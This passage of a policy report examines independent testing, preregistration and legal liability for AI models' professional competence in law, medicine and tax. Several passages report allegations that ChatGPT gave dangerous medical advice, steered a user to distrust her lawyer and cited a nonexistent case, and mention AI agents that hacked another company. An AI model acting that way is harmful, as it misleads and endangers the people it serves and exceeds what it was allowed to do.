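Professional regulators could strengthen testers like Vals, but they had no visible part in its first legal study, whose acknowledgements list law firms, university researchers and an industry group but no bar association. Regulators in law and finance mostly license people and firms, not software, but they could still influence vendors through the people they license. A bar association could tell lawyers to use only research tools whose makers accept outside tests, which would make it much more expensive for a vendor to decline. There is a precedent in health insurance, where plans on the exchanges set up by the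 US Affordable Care Act need accreditation from a recognised body, as Fierce Healthcare notes.

### How the bodies compare

The table leaves out the American Heart Association's laboratory, which was still in preparation in early 2026.

| Body | Access without the developer's consent | Private test data | Income independent of the verdict | Freedom to publish failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI's planned laboratories | Not settled | Planned, using real patients' data | Not settled | Promised |
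| BeeKeeperAI | No | Yes, hospital records | Doubtful, because the developer pays | No, the developer decides |
| AI Airlock | No | No standard test | Yes, public money | Publishes case studies, but gives no pass or fail |
| Vals AI, legal products | No | Yes | Doubtful, because some vendors are customers | Limited, because vendors can withdraw |
| Vals AI, general models | Yes | Yes, until the developer receives the questions | Doubtful, because it charges companies it evaluates | Yes, it has published weak results |
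| Joint Commission and URAC | Don't test products | – | – | – |
| Consumer Technology Association | Doesn't test products | – | – | – |

Vals' tests of general models come closest to independent testing for a profession, though its income is the main reason to doubt its independence. Academic studies can avoid that problem. The blind physician test at NYU Langone, for instance, used a hospital's own unpublished questions. But academics seldom repeat a study every time a developer releases a new model, as a permanent body could.

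### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they chose and paid. The rules already included some safeguards: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

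These safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new audit system for two years. They chose an auditor at random for each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. If the checks were independent, an auditor who falsified reports on ten plants would have had about an 11% chance of escaping every check (0.8¹⁰). In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

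Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often just under it. The new system reduced these false readings by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut it most.

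Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would still get more work, even with occasional checks. And without any checks, a plant could bribe an auditor no matter how well the fund paid.

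Wohnig and colleagues describe credit-rating agencies such as Moody's as the kind of oversight that AI lacks. Duflo and colleagues use rating agencies as an example of the same conflict of interest they found in Gujarat. They cite research that compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

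### What would carry over to AI

BeeKeeperAI's customers choose and pay their tester, just as Gujarat's plants chose and paid their auditors, so the same conflict of interest arises. Gujarat's old safeguards were stricter on paper than a rule that testers must disclose their conflicts, and auditors still filed false reports. A body that relies on disclosure alone therefore has little reason to be confident in its testers' reports.

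The 80% figure does not carry over to AI testing, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Some of Gujarat's auditors seem to have made up readings, but there is no sign that AI testers invent scores. Vals also has customers who want accurate results because they are choosing a model, while the main reader of Gujarat's audits was a regulator who had stopped taking them seriously.

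Checking a tester's work would be harder for AI because two lawyers may honestly disagree about a memo, while two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings. A checking system can allow for this by looking at the direction of the disagreements. Suppose a second team re-marks 200 answers as pass or fail and disagrees with the tester on 29% of them, the rate at which GDPval's experts disagreed. If both teams are equally strict, the disagreements should roughly cancel out and leave their pass rates about four percentage points apart (√(0.29/200) = 0.038), so a tester whose pass rate was ten points higher than the second team's would stand out.

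Gujarat could also require plants to take part. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure, although more than a quarter of the plants in the experiment still submitted none in the first year. A maker of legal software, by contrast, could withdraw if it were assigned a strict tester. Random assignment would therefore work best at first for general models, which testers can access without permission.

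Better audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator punished plants with very high readings. Developers of general models face no similar penalty for a poor score in tax law. Buyers would have to respond instead, by choosing another model or checking the weak model's tax work more carefully. They can do so only if the tester publishes results by field.

Money need not be an obstacle. At about $27,000 to mark one model's work in one field, testing ten developers' models in 20 fields would cost $5.4 million a round, plus the cost of writing the questions. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, hospitals and law firms could share the cost, or a government could pay, as Britain does for the AI Airlock. Whoever contributes, the fund would have to choose the testers itself and pay them the same whatever the score. CHAI's experience suggests settling those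 terms before announcing any laboratories.

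## Duties to register evaluations and publish all results

Even a well-funded independent tester would see only part of the evidence, because developers run many tests that outsiders never hear about. A law could reveal more of it by requiring developers to register each test before they run it and publish the result, whatever it is. Medicine already does this with clinical trials. Researchers file their plan in a register that records the date, so anyone can see if a result is missing.

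*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts the idea to AI. Before collecting any data, evaluators would file a plan setting out what they want to learn, which tests they will use and how they will analyse the answers. Afterwards they would file a report explaining every departure from the plan. They could still replace a faulty test or explore an unexpected result, but readers would know which decisions the evaluators had made in advance.

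### Registering a test of contract review

Suppose a developer wants to advertise its next model to law firms as a reviewer of contracts. It might register this plan:

| Item | What the developer files | What this would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, and how many other candidates will take the test | Publishing only the luckiest of several versions |
| Test | 200 contracts: 50 leases, 50 supply contracts, 50 software licences and 50 employment contracts | Leaving out the type of contract with the worst score |
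| Main measure | The share of contracts in which the model finds every risky clause | Switching to a more flattering measure |
| Set-up | One prompt, and one run per contract | Rerunning the test with new prompts until the score improves |
| Marking | Two outside lawyers, with a third to settle disagreements | Replacing strict markers with lenient ones |
| Comparison | Two named competing models | Comparing the model only with weaker ones |
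| Dates | Run by March 1, publish by April 1 | Publishing nothing |

Suppose the model finds every risky clause in 80% of the leases, 76% of the supply contracts, 64% of the software licences and 28% of the employment contracts, or 62% of all the contracts. It also finds 93% of all the individual risky clauses. Without a registered plan, the developer could advertise just the 93%, or the 80% for leases. A law firm that had seen a registered plan would know to look for the 62% and the score on employment contracts.

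*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask whether researchers shared their model and prompts in advance, and how many configurations they tried. The set-up matters because a developer that tries three prompts and two measures, and can report the score for any of the four types of contract or the total, has 30 scores to choose from.

If April 1 passes without a result, the entry remains in the register. The developer then can't pretend to have nothing to disclose as easily as the managers in Dye's model can. But it may have cancelled the test for an innocent reason, and it should be able to say so.

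Registration doesn't stop a developer from choosing an easy test, or from running the test secretly and registering it only if the score is good. Carro and colleagues suggest inviting comments on the plan, because even a small change requested by a reviewer would make the secret result unusable. Another safeguard is to register the test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this on March 25, 2026, after trying its method on 14 existing models. The paper fixed the whole procedure, including the rules for which future models would qualify, and then applied it to six models released later.

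A registered plan can also help people who don't intend to mislead anyone. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) describes a small interview study in which machine-learning researchers tried a registration template on a sample prediction task. Without it, several of them might have reported biased estimates of their model's performance. Although the study was small, it suggests that a registered plan can limit motivated judgement, which a duty to publish alone would not address.

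### Two records of the same antidepressant trials

The best evidence of what selective reporting can do comes from medicine. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must report its trials to the FDA, including those that failed. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with what doctors could read in journals.

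| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked. According to the FDA, only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) did. The drugs' measured benefit was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, and the difference ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

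The FDA considered 24 of the 36 unsuccessful trials negative and 12 questionable, according to *In the Literature* (2009). Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

Some researchers changed the measure of success after the fact. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including these 74. Articles on ten negative trials presented them as positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or swapping the main outcome with a secondary one. Nobody could have detected the swaps without the FDA's copy of the original plans. A developer that planned to report the 62% for contract review and then advertised the 93% would be making the same kind of swap.

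The FDA had the full results, but doctors relied on the journals. Giving results to a regulator therefore does little to help buyers unless someone also publishes them.

### What trial registration achieved

The United States opened a public trial register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the registration rate rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required researchers to post basic results.

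Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Of the unsuccessful trials, 47% were published accurately, up from 11% of the older ones on a slightly revised count. Published results exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit roughly half as much.

Their list of trials also allows a rough comparison of registered and unregistered ones. Of the 15 unsuccessful trials, eight have an identifier from a public register. Six of those eight were reported accurately in journals, and the other two appeared only in a combined article that made them look successful. Of the seven trials without an identifier, one was reported accurately and six never appeared. This is consistent with registration making results harder to hide. But five of those six missing trials tested the same drug, so one company's practices could explain most of the difference.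 Turner and colleagues add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved reporting even without new rules.

Many researchers still ignore the rules. Turner and colleagues cite a study of depression treatments which found that proper registration and reporting were still very rare several years after they became compulsory. Many journals that officially require registration still publish trials that researchers registered late or not at all. The US government had also left uncollected more than $5 billion in fines that had built up under the 2007 law.

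The journals' announcement had a quick effect because researchers needed somewhere to publish. AI developers do not need journals, because they can publish scores on their own websites. Large buyers, such as hospitals and government departments, could take the journals' role by refusing to consider unregistered results when choosing a model. Developers would then have a reason to register tests even if regulators seldom imposed fines.

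### What AI laws require

No major AI law requires developers to register tests of ordinary professional competence. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to document them. Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results, and to give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also give companies that build products on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

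These duties could help a company that builds a contract-review tool. A law firm that subscribes to a finished chatbot has no equivalent right to the information, and the public cannot see the technical file. The Act also doesn't require a developer to test its model on contracts, so the AI Office could receive a complete file that contains nothing about legal work.

The Act requires more testing of the most powerful models, but mainly for systemic risks, such as help with making weapons. Carro and colleagues note that developers who sign the accompanying Code of Practice must carry out state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to those risks. A model's failure to notice a clause in an employment contract wouldn't normally count as a systemic risk.

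California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also focuses on extreme harm. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Bad tax advice wouldn't count, even if thousands of people lost money. Developers must state a new model's intended uses, but the law doesn't require them to show that the model performs well in those uses. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also deals mainly with severe risks.

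### Medical devices with AI

Medical device law deals much more directly with competence, but it often requires less evidence than people might expect. Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The maker usually doesn't have to run a new clinical trial, and the older product may never have had one either.

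Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for public evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025:

| Evidence | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the register | 12 | 0.9% |
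| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial measured outcomes for patients, such as deaths or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

In radiology, only three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and only nine reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older patients. A hospital would therefore struggle to learn from these trials where a device performs badly.

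The figure of 34 is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, some of which they could not read in full, and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. The makers may also have tested their devices without publishing the results. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices in which 24% had no clinical performance study and 44% had studies that the makers had not reported publicly. A duty to publish could make those studies available without any new trials.

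The 34 registered trials also show how a register helps outsiders notice missing results. Anyone can see that 22 of them have no posted results and ask why, although some of those may still be running. For the other 1,323 devices, outsiders don't know which results to ask for.

As in Britain, general chatbots may avoid these rules if their makers don't present them as medical. Tobey and colleagues observe that some companies seem to avoid the FDA by presenting their mental-health chatbots as wellness products. OpenAI's disclaimer about ChatGPT Health may have a similar effect. But device law can cover a language model if its maker presents it as a clinical tool. In 2025 Prof. Valmed, a decision-support product that uses an OpenAI model, became the first of its kind to receive European approval as a moderate-risk device.

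### Voluntary standards

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft guide for people who evaluate language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the guide covers choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. According to Manifund's *PRML*, a funding appeal for a registration tool, the draft compares writing down criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. But the guide is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, so it would not apply to the contract-review test above, in which lawyers mark the answers.

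A developer could commit in advance to what it will conclude from a result, as well as to a test method. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), another standard, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. At a minimum, a developer must state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. The rule would work just as well for tests of ordinary competence. For example, a developer could declare before testing that it won't advertise its model for work on employment contracts if the model scores below 60%. A score of 28% would then be hard to explain away.

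Few evaluators seem to have taken up registration. *Evaluation Cards* includes a field for a link to a registered plan, and found it filled in for none of 635 benchmarks. The practice is new to AI and voluntary, so this is weak evidence of resistance. But developers also leave out much simpler information. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them.

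Of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark in the collection, 98.2% had results from only one party. Voluntary reporting therefore rarely gives readers a second party's score to compare with the first.

### Updates and exploratory tests

Even a developer that changes its model every few weeks can register and publish an evaluation each time, because it can reuse the plan. The researchers who registered a procedure for future models applied it to releases from four companies without starting again. Most of the remaining cost is marking, so a developer could run automated tests after every update and pay experts only for major releases.

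The more serious difficulty is deciding which tests these duties should cover. Engineers constantly test models during development, and publishing every quick check would make the important results hard to find. Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol is poorly suited to purely exploratory work, projects with very short deadlines, and routine tests with settled methods.

An exemption for exploratory tests would be reasonable if developers had to label a test as exploratory before running it and couldn't use the score in advertising. If they could label tests afterward, they could exempt any test that went badly.

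An exemption for all internal tests would go too far. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those in industry based their own safety evaluations on user logs, feedback and deliberate attempts to make models fail, not on published benchmarks. Five interviews about safety can't show how companies test legal or medical competence. But if companies test it the same way, a duty that covered only public benchmarks would miss the evidence they use to make decisions.

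### Leaked questions and trade secrets

A developer can publish a test plan without revealing the questions by including a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file of questions. Changing even one word of the file produces a different code, so an auditor who later sees the questions can check that they are the original ones. A dishonest developer could still file hashes for ten tests and reveal only the one that went well, so the register should show how many tests each company has filed and list every one whose results are overdue.

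An independent body can also keep test questions hidden from developers. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Specialists supply the tasks, and NIST runs leading models on them. The programme began with quantum science, genomics and public safety, but could add law or accounting if suitable organisations provided the data. Participation is voluntary, and early results will cover few tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

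Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because the contract-review plan contains nothing about how the developer built or trained its model. The plan could still reveal which customers the company hopes to win and when it intends to launch. The register could keep the plan confidential until the model goes on sale, then publish it with the result. Developers could perhaps also keep the scores of abandoned versions private if they disclosed how many they had tested. Readers could then allow for luck in the best score, as with the 27 versions Meta tested on Arena.

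### A required minimum set of tests

Economic theory predicts that a duty to publish every result may lead developers to test less. Drug companies can't easily respond this way, because they need trials to get their products approved, but an AI developer can sell a model to law firms without testing it on contracts. If a law made only registered tests risky, developers might avoid the risk by not registering any.

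Lawmakers could deal with this by requiring a minimum set of tests. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose something similar for medical devices. Before authorisation, makers would test a device on existing data from varied groups of patients and report the results for each group. Studies of at least 500 patients in ordinary clinical work would follow around the time of authorisation, and trials of at least 2,000 would later measure whether patients did better.

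For general-purpose models, the first of these steps alone would be a large improvement. A rule could require a developer to publish at least one result, broken down by type of task, for each profession to which it advertises. It should also cover fields that are popular according to usage records. Otherwise a developer could stop advertising to lawyers and publish no results on legal work, while its model still answered millions of legal questions.

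An independent body would need to hold the test questions and keep replacing them, as Wohnig and colleagues propose for private benchmarks. Developers might also stop running tests that aren't required. But buyers would have comparable scores for every major model in the most important fields, which they don't have now.

The minimum would need to depend on a company's size. At the earlier estimate of $27,000 to mark one model's work in one field, marking ten fields would cost $270,000 per major release, plus the cost of writing the questions. OpenAI or Google could easily pay that, but a start-up might not be able to. A revenue threshold would protect small companies, though a start-up that sells only to law firms should still have to publish a test of legal work.

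## Liability and enforcement against overstated competence

A developer that exaggerates what its model can do may face a lawsuit or a fine, even if no AI law required it to test the model. Regulators and users have mostly relied on older laws about deceptive advertising, failure to warn, defective products and practising a profession without a licence.

Scott Winters, a US pastor, drew on all four when he sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him to rest at home for weeks, until blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out what most of these claims require in California, and the rules elsewhere in the United States are broadly similar:

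| Legal route | What the person suing must show | Does it matter whether the developer knew of the weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive advertising | The claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affected their choice | Usually not, and having no evidence for the claim can itself break the law |
| Failure to warn | The developer gave no adequate warning of a danger, and a proper warning would have prevented the harm | Yes, but dangers it could have discovered also count |
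| Defective product | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its design's risks outweighed the benefits, and this caused the harm | Not under strict liability, but knowledge can help prove negligence and justify punitive damages |
| Unlicensed practice | The developer did work that the law reserves for licensed people | No, and good advice is no defence |

California requires a company to warn of dangers that were "known or knowable" when it sold the product. A developer that never tested its model can't plead ignorance of a fault that an ordinary test would have revealed. Outside researchers tested ChatGPT Health's triage advice in three days, so a court could reasonably conclude that OpenAI was able to find the same errors.

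Product liability is much less useful to people who rely on a chatbot for legal or accounting help. It generally covers injuries and damaged property, not purely financial losses, so a taxpayer who pays a penalty because a chatbot invented a deduction would usually need another kind of claim. US courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot counts as a product.

### Two settlements over advertised competence

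In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", had neither tested whether its AI worked as well as a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check its legal features. The final order, which the commissioners approved in January 2025, requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company also may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. The FTC's case page describes the proposed restriction more broadly, as covering claims to replace any professional service.

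DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, so no court decided how good its legal work was.

The FTC based its case against DoNotPay on a specific claim and the lack of evidence for it, so it did not need internal documents showing that the company knew its service was weak. Avoiding tests may protect a company in some lawsuits, but it makes the company more vulnerable to this kind of action.

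The payment may still be too small to change how companies behave. If marking one model's work in one field costs $27,000, as estimated earlier, a test would have cost DoNotPay about a seventh of the settlement. But a company that saw only a one-in-ten chance of FTC action would expect to pay $19,300 on average, less than the test would cost.

In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General said the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four hospitals in Texas were using the software. The state law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*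 (2024).

*The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that Pieces agreed either to disclose clearly what its figures mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. If Pieces chose only to disclose, hospitals would understand the figures better but still wouldn't know whether they were accurate.

The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately. The attorney general announced the state's view as the finding of an investigation, but no court tested it.

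### What an error rate leaves out

A rate of one in 100,000 means little until a hospital knows which errors the company counts and what it divides them by. Suppose some medical software makes one error in 2% of its summaries. The company classes one error in 100 as severe, and each summary contains 20 statements. The company could then describe the same performance in three ways:

| What the company counts | Rate |
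|---|---|
| Summaries with any error | 2,000 per 100,000 |
| Summaries with a severe error | 20 per 100,000 |
| Statements with a severe error | 1 per 100,000 |

All three rates are accurate. Pieces had announced that its software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At the invented rates in the table, 5.4 million summaries would contain 108,000 errors, 1,080 of them severe.

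The labels on error rates can also confuse buyers. Pieces advertised both a "critical" and a "severe" hallucination rate. A doctor couldn't tell from those words alone whether a wrong dose would count as critical, severe or neither, or whether the company counted errors that hospital staff had corrected before saving the summary.

Very low error rates also take a lot of work to verify. To be 95% confident that a rate is below one in 100,000, a company would need to check about 300,000 items and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. An automated grader could do it faster, but the published rate would depend on how many errors the grader missed. A hospital should therefore ask how many items the company checked, and who or what checked them.

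### Lawsuits still awaiting a decision

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that it broke consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. Most of the reported allegations concern children, self-harm and violence, but the states also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. In one case, false medical information allegedly led to a user's overdose, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*.

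Idaho alleges that OpenAI's safety claims increased people's trust in ChatGPT, which brought the company more users, personal data and revenue, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*.

The states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tests ChatGPT adequately, as Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports. If the cases go ahead, the states could demand internal test records as evidence, and some of those records might cover medical advice.

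OpenAI replied that it has already built protections for children, will keep improving them, and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies, according to KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The day after the states sued, Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted that no court had established the allegations. On December 4, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the states' claims as allegations.

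An earlier suit by Florida, from June 2026, deals more directly with professional competence. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts reports of invented court cases and bad tax advice with OpenAI's marketing, including chief executive Sam Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It also alleges that OpenAI's advertisements encouraged people to manage their healthcare with ChatGPT but did not mention its mistakes.

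Florida's evidence is uneven. Its tax example comes from a single news article, which can't show how often ChatGPT gets taxes wrong. Florida also cites the study by Bean and colleagues as evidence that AI misdiagnoses people as often as they misdiagnose themselves, although the models in that study did much better when tested without human users. The study may still help Florida, because OpenAI advertised ChatGPT to the public.

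Winters alleges that GPT-4o told him he had a nervous system disorder, that his dizzy spells were not yet serious and, hours before his emergency, that his tender groin was nothing dangerous. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. OpenAI's terms of use also require people to accept that they rely on its output at their own risk.

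Some of what Winters cites fits his case poorly. His complaint points to the triage test of ChatGPT Health, but that product came out in 2026 and ran on a different model from the one he used. His lawyers also rely on a California law about implied health licences that took effect more than five months after his embolism. His own chat records are much better evidence. If he wins, the effects could go beyond damages. Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* reports that he wants the court to suspend OpenAI's consumer health products until independent audits certify them as safe.

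The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for $10.3 million over legal help that ChatGPT allegedly gave Graciela Dela Torre, the insurer's opponent in court. Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon Life in January 2024. When she later wanted to reopen the case, her lawyer told her she couldn't. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to distrust him and then wrote dozens of court filings for her. One filing cited a case that does not exist, according to National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026).

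OpenAI asked the court to dismiss *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, arguing that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool" that predicts words (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney*, 2026). The case was still pending in October 2026, according to Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026). Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting it both ways because it also praised ChatGPT for improving access to justice. The two positions are compatible, however, since a tool can help people without understanding anything.

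Whether ChatGPT may practise law is a poor test of its legal ability. If a court decided that only licensed people may write filings like those in Nippon Life, OpenAI could lose even if every filing had been excellent. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that Nippon Life is really a product liability case, because the fault lay in ChatGPT's design. That approach would at least lead the court to examine how the system works.

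### New and proposed rules

California's section 4999.9, which Winters cites, prohibits AI developers and deployers from implying that a licensed person is providing health advice. Like Google's usage policy, it requires honesty about expertise but not accuracy. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that when Nippon Life sued, New York legislators were advancing a bill against chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, and that the bill would let users sue.

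The EU's new Product Liability Directive could have a larger effect. It explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person doesn't have to show that the developer was careless or knew about the defect. A court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

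The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it does little about bad tax advice. It may not cover all medical advice either. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive's preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. But a chatbot's advice comes from software, which is a product, so courts may treat it differently from a newspaper column.

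The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That might cover an AI agent that damages another company's computers. It would probably not help someone who loses money by following a chatbot's tax advice, because that person is the developer's customer.

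### Does liability make developers more candid?

Winters' lawyers cite OpenAI's GPT-4o model card, which acknowledged that health applications needed more research, as evidence that the company knew about the danger. They also describe OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy as a fundamental change that came too late, although its rule on medical advice was less new than they suggest. Nippon Life cites an OpenAI report about AI agents that hacked another company as evidence that OpenAI's models act deliberately. A cautious company lawyer might conclude from these cases that OpenAI should publish less.

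But the law on warnings also gives a developer that knows about a weakness a good reason to disclose it. Winters' lawyers call the notice that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" inadequate, and a specific warning about medical advice would have given OpenAI a stronger defence. The bigger problem is that developers may choose not to look for weaknesses.

Suppose a model has a weakness that would cause users $10 million of harm. If the developer never tests for it, users can prove in 30% of cases that it should have known. If the developer tests and hides the result, users win 80% of cases, and courts double the damages as punishment. If it tests and warns users, they avoid half the harm and win 20% of cases over the rest, but the developer loses $4 million in sales.

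| What the developer does | Expected damages | Lost sales | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tests | $3 million | – | $3 million |
| Tests and hides the result | $16 million | – | $16 million |
| Tests and warns users | $1 million | $4 million | $5 million |

With these invented figures, a developer that suspects a weakness does best by not testing for it, and users suffer twice as much harm as they would if warned. A developer that expects a good result has more reason to test.

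Courts or legislators could change this by making it more expensive not to test. If users won 60% of cases against a developer that advertised its model for a field without testing it there, never testing would cost the developer $6 million. It would then do better to test and warn users. Strict liability would raise the cost of not testing further, because users wouldn't have to prove that the developer should have known about the weakness.

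### Protecting tests that developers disclose

Another way to encourage testing would be to stop people from using a test against a developer that disclosed it promptly. US federal courts already have a similar rule for repairs. An injured person can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective, partly because companies might otherwise delay repairs. California has a similar rule for negligence claims, which might prevent Winters from using OpenAI's October 2025 policy to prove negligence. But courts have generally refused to extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair.

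The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy is a closer model. It reduces fines for companies that look for their own violations, report them within 21 days and correct them, usually within 60 days. The agency can still recover the money a company saved by breaking the rules, and the policy doesn't protect the company from private lawsuits.

In the example above, even complete protection for a disclosed test would save the developer at most $1 million. Testing and warning would still cost it $4 million in lost sales, compared with $3 million for never testing. Protection helps most when a developer avoids testing mainly because it fears lawsuits, and much less when it mainly fears losing customers.

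Protection would also deprive injured people of evidence they can rarely get elsewhere. A patient might be unable to prove that a developer knew about a dangerous error for a year before warning anyone. A developer could also abuse the protection by repeating a test it already knew the model would fail, publishing the result deep in a 200-page card, and continuing to advertise the model for the same work.

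A narrower rule could follow the environmental policy by reducing fines and punitive damages but not compensation. The developer would have to publish the result within, say, 30 days of first seeing it, and warn users where they ask their questions. It would lose the protection if it kept advertising the model as competent in that field. The narrower rule would be fairer to injured people, but it would give the developer less reason to test.

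The FTC's approach to DoNotPay seems more promising because it penalises a company for claiming competence without evidence and takes nothing away from the people its product harms. Its main limitation is that a developer can avoid it by advertising vaguely. A company that promises a helpful assistant instead of a "robot lawyer" may not need evidence about legal work, even if millions of people ask the assistant for legal advice.
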